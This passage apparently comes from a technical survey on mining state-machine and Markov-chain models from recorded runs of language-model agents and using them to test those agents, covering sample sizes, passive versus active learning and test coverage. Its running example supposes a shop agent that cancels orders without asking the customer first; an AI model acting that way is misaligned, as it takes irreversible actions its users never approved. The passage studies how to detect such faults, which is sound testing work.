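where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observations in the two cells and $\alpha$ sets the confidence level. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 100 observations per cell, the shares have to differ by more than 27 percentage points. Detecting a difference of five points takes about 2,950 observations per cell.

The other condition causes trouble when violations are rare. Suppose the agent calls *confirm* after 1% of refusals, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. If two cells each hold 100 refusals, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them contains a *confirm*, in which case the learner wrongly splits one state into two. Tappler and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to the true one in the limit, so such errors disappear with enough data, but the proof doesn't establish how many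 runs are needed.

The first experiment used a simulated robot that moves around a grid and sometimes slips, depending on the terrain. The learner recovered all 35 states from 391,530 runs. It estimated the robot's best chance of reaching its goal within 11 steps at 96.5%, and the true value was 96.2%.

Choosing the inputs made a big difference. Tappler and colleagues compared their method with a passive one, which learns from whatever recordings it gets, like the algorithm that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*. With about the same amount of data, the passive method found only 21 states and estimated the chance of success at 23.1%.

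The active experiment took two minutes because the robot was simulated. Running the same number of one-minute conversations with an agent one after another would take about nine months.

### Models learned from language-model agents

Recent work on agents has therefore used far less data. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent that looks for security weaknesses in test machines, with 20 runs of up to 20 turns for each machine. A language model sorted the agent's actions and their results into categories, merged those with the same meaning and then labelled every step. The passive learning algorithm Alergia turned the labelled runs into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition.

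Alergia merges two nodes in the tree of runs only if what follows them looks statistically similar. It could keep the two *details* nodes in the shop's recordings apart, because *confirm* follows one and *reply* follows the other. Under the bound above with $\alpha=0.05$, it would need at least eight conversations of each kind to do so, even though the agent does opposite things in them.

With 20 runs per machine, the probabilities in these chains are rough. One chain had 57 states, learned from at most 400 turns, or about seven turns per state. In another, the agent took one branch 30% of the time. Even if all 20 runs had reached that decision point, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 54%. That may be precise enough to explain an agent's general strategy, which was the main purpose, but it is much too imprecise to check a 1% ceiling on violations.

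*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain over conditions that experts choose, and gives a formula for how many observations each state needs. Its driving study used only 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than the formula requires, and the driving software contained no language model.

Models of older kinds of assistant are easier to learn. Li, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *VUI Testing of VPA Apps via Behavior Model-Enhanced LLM Agents*, test apps for voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, building a state machine as they go. In these apps, each user input triggers a fixed function, and only the wording of the reply may be random. Once a language model groups the replies by function, the app behaves deterministically. Grouping would help less with the shop's agent, because its choice between *question* and *lookup* is itself random.

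### A faulty agent conforms to its own model

Suppose the shop's agent never asks before it cancels an order. Every recorded cancellation then follows the sequence *request, confirm, done, reply*, and so does the mined graph. A test that uses this graph as its standard will pass the agent.

Better learning doesn't help. If a model $s$ describes a system $i$ perfectly, then

$$out(i \text{ after } \sigma)=out(s \text{ after } \sigma)$$

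for every trace $\sigma$, so $i\ \mathbf{ioco}\ s$ holds however badly the system behaves. If the system does fail a test against a model learned from it, either the learner missed something or the system has changed.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their graph "cannot judge correctness itself". AgentEval's functional tests have a related weakness, because they treat the values the agent stated during exploration as correct. In one test, the retail agent gave a price difference as $7.01 when it was $8.01. If it had made that mistake during exploration, $7.01 would have become the expected answer, and a corrected agent would have failed the test.

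One solution is to take the standard of correctness from a source other than the agent. In AgentEval's boundary tests, the graph determines where to test, and a language model decides what a good agent should do there. This works for widely shared expectations, such as asking before cancelling an expensive booking, but less well for a company's own rules. The telecom agent's policy, for example, allows it to resume a suspended line only after the customer has paid all overdue bills, which an outsider might not guess. In the experiments, the auditor rejected tests that contradicted the policy, but a tester without the policy can't do this.

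Li and colleagues use fixed checks, such as whether an app quits without saying goodbye or asks for private information without permission. These checks require no knowledge of the particular app, but they can find only problems that would count as faults in almost any app. Cho and colleagues use labels that mark whether each recorded run succeeded, so someone had to define success first. Their best predictor gave a failing run a higher risk score than a passing one 94% of the time.

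A written rule is more precise. A program can run the confirmation rule's automaton alongside the mined graph and search for a path that ends in a violation. In the graph made from the two correct conversations, it would find *request, question, no, lookup, details, confirm*. The real agent may never do this, so the tester has to check by refusing the cancellation and watching what the agent does after the lookup. The graph is useful even though it is wrong, because the tester uses it to choose a test and then judges the result by the rule.

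Another reply is to compare versions of the agent. Lin and colleagues suggest rerunning AgentEval's tests whenever the agent changes. If someone has checked the old version, a difference is a good reason to investigate. Otherwise, a repaired fault will look like a failure, and a fault present in both versions will go unnoticed.

Random behaviour makes the comparison harder. If a transition occurs in 1% of conversations, it has a 23% chance of being missing from 100 recordings of the old version and present in 100 of the new one, even if nothing has changed. A graph can also be too coarse to show a real change. Cho and colleagues built one graph from the runs of four different language models on customer-service tasks, and it could replay all four models' runs. Switching between those models might change how often the agent takes each path without adding any arrows to the graph.

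The shop could also ask someone who knows its rules to review and correct the graph. This removes the circularity, because the corrected graph states what the agent is allowed to do. But AgentEval's graphs of the banking agent had 96 activities on average, which is a lot to check. The reviewer could also miss the problem with the *details* node, since *confirm* and *reply* are both reasonable next steps in some conversations.

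Simplifying the graph makes it easier to read but can remove evidence of faults. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced their 57-state model to seven states by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They also describe a method that keeps only the most probable transitions from each state. Both are sensible ways to explain how an agent usually succeeds, but they remove the parts a reviewer would need to find rare violations.

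### Observed and possible behaviour

Tests that cover every node of a mined graph cover only what the agent did in the recorded sessions. AgentEval's published example graph, for the airline agent, has 46 activities and 54 transitions. Twelve sessions of six turns contain at most 60 steps from one turn to the next, so at least 48 of the 54 transitions must have occurred exactly once.

The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations that occurred only once, which here is at least 80%. This estimate is too high for ordinary conversations, because AgentEval deliberately looks for new behaviour, but it suggests that the graph was far from complete when exploration stopped.

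AgentEval's count of distinct boundaries can't be compared with a total, because nobody has a list of them all. For functional tests, Lin and colleagues did have a handwritten list of documented behaviours. The tests, which came from the same recordings as the graphs, covered 95% of that list for the airline and retail agents, 87% for telecom and 72% for banking, which had the largest graphs.

If customers never say no during exploration, the mined graph of the shop's agent has no node for a refusal, and a test suite could cover the entire graph without checking whether the agent accepts a refusal.
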